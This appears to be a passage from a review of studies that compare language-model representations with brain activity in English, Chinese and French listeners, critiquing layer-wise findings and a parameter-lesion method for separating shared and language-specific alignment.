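Earlier studies had reported that deeper layers of a model best predict regions that handle more complex aspects of language, suggesting that the model and the brain go through similar stages. Yang and colleagues found little sign of this. For most pairs of layers, prediction scores differed in few regions. Within one language, the best layer for a region usually stayed the same when the researchers resampled the participants, but whether a region had a stable best layer in one language was almost unrelated to whether it had one in another (correlations of 0.001 to 0.022).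 GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, tested only on English, showed no simple progression either. The latents did change from layer to layer, so the similar scores don't mean that the layers were identical.

Results from fastText, a much simpler model, challenge the idea of shared stages even more. FastText gives each word the same vector in every sentence and has no layers for combining words, yet it predicted brain activity as well as multilingual BERT or better in all three languages. Within BERT, context did improve predictions. For English, the last layer explained activity in 46 regions that the input vectors could not, while the input vectors explained nothing that the last layer missed. But BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, so the comparison may underestimate what a longer context contributes.

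Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can predict brain activity without computing anything the way the brain does. The model and the brain may both reflect regularities of meaning found in any language. This objection applies to every encoding study, including those with bilinguals, because a good prediction score shows only that the model's numbers contain information related to the brain's activity.

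### Damaging the model to narrow the possibilities

One reply is to damage part of a model and see whether its predictions get worse. If they do, the match depends on that part, which rules out explanations in which it plays no role. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, did this with two sizes each of Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, from about 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese or French and calculated the importance of every parameter $\theta_i$ for language *L*:

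$$I_L(\theta_i) = |\theta_i| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta_i^{(t)}}\right|$$

The sum is large if small changes to the parameter would often have changed the model's error $\mathcal{L}_L$ during this training. To find a shared core, the researchers added the three languages' scores and took the 1% of parameters with the highest totals. To find parameters specific to English, they took each parameter's percentile rank in English and subtracted the higher of its ranks in French and Chinese. A parameter at 0.95 in English, 0.60 in French and 0.40 in Chinese would score 0.35. They then set the selected parameters to zero.

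Removing the core reduced the models' correlation with brain activity by 60% on average. The losses were largest in temporal and inferior frontal regions, and smaller in French listeners than in the other two groups. Removing randomly chosen parameters served as a control.

But the core lesion damaged the model's language ability broadly. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. Guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model was much worse than guessing. Its poor prediction of brain activity is therefore hardly surprising. The random control doesn't fully solve this problem, because the importance score favours large parameters and a random selection would mostly remove small ones. Cui and colleagues acknowledge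 the problem and propose comparing lesions that damage language ability equally but remove different parameters.

The core may also be less shared than its name suggests, because parameters are ranked only by the sum of their scores across languages. A parameter that scores 9 for English and 0 for the other languages would rank above one that scores 2 for each.

The language-specific lesions did less damage. In Mistral-8B, the researchers' main example, removing the parameters specific to English, Chinese or French worsened predictions most for listeners of that language. The English and French lesions also affected predictions for each other's listeners more than for Chinese listeners. Cui and colleagues take these results as evidence that the brain has a largely shared system with smaller specialisations for particular languages.

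A simpler explanation requires no specialisation in the brain. The researchers gave the model the English text of the story to predict the English listeners' brain activity. Removing parameters that matter for English makes the model worse at representing that text, so its predictions for people who heard it should get worse even if all 112 brains work in the same way. The greater overlap between English and French could also come from how the model handles the two languages.

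Cui and colleagues also mapped where the losses were specific to one language and found scattered patches within the language network. These could reflect real specialisation, but the French recordings came from a different scanner, and each group heard a different narrator and translation. Testing bilinguals, as they suggest, would remove the differences between people and scanners. The texts would still differ, however, so a lesion that weakens the model's English would probably still worsen predictions for the English half of the session.
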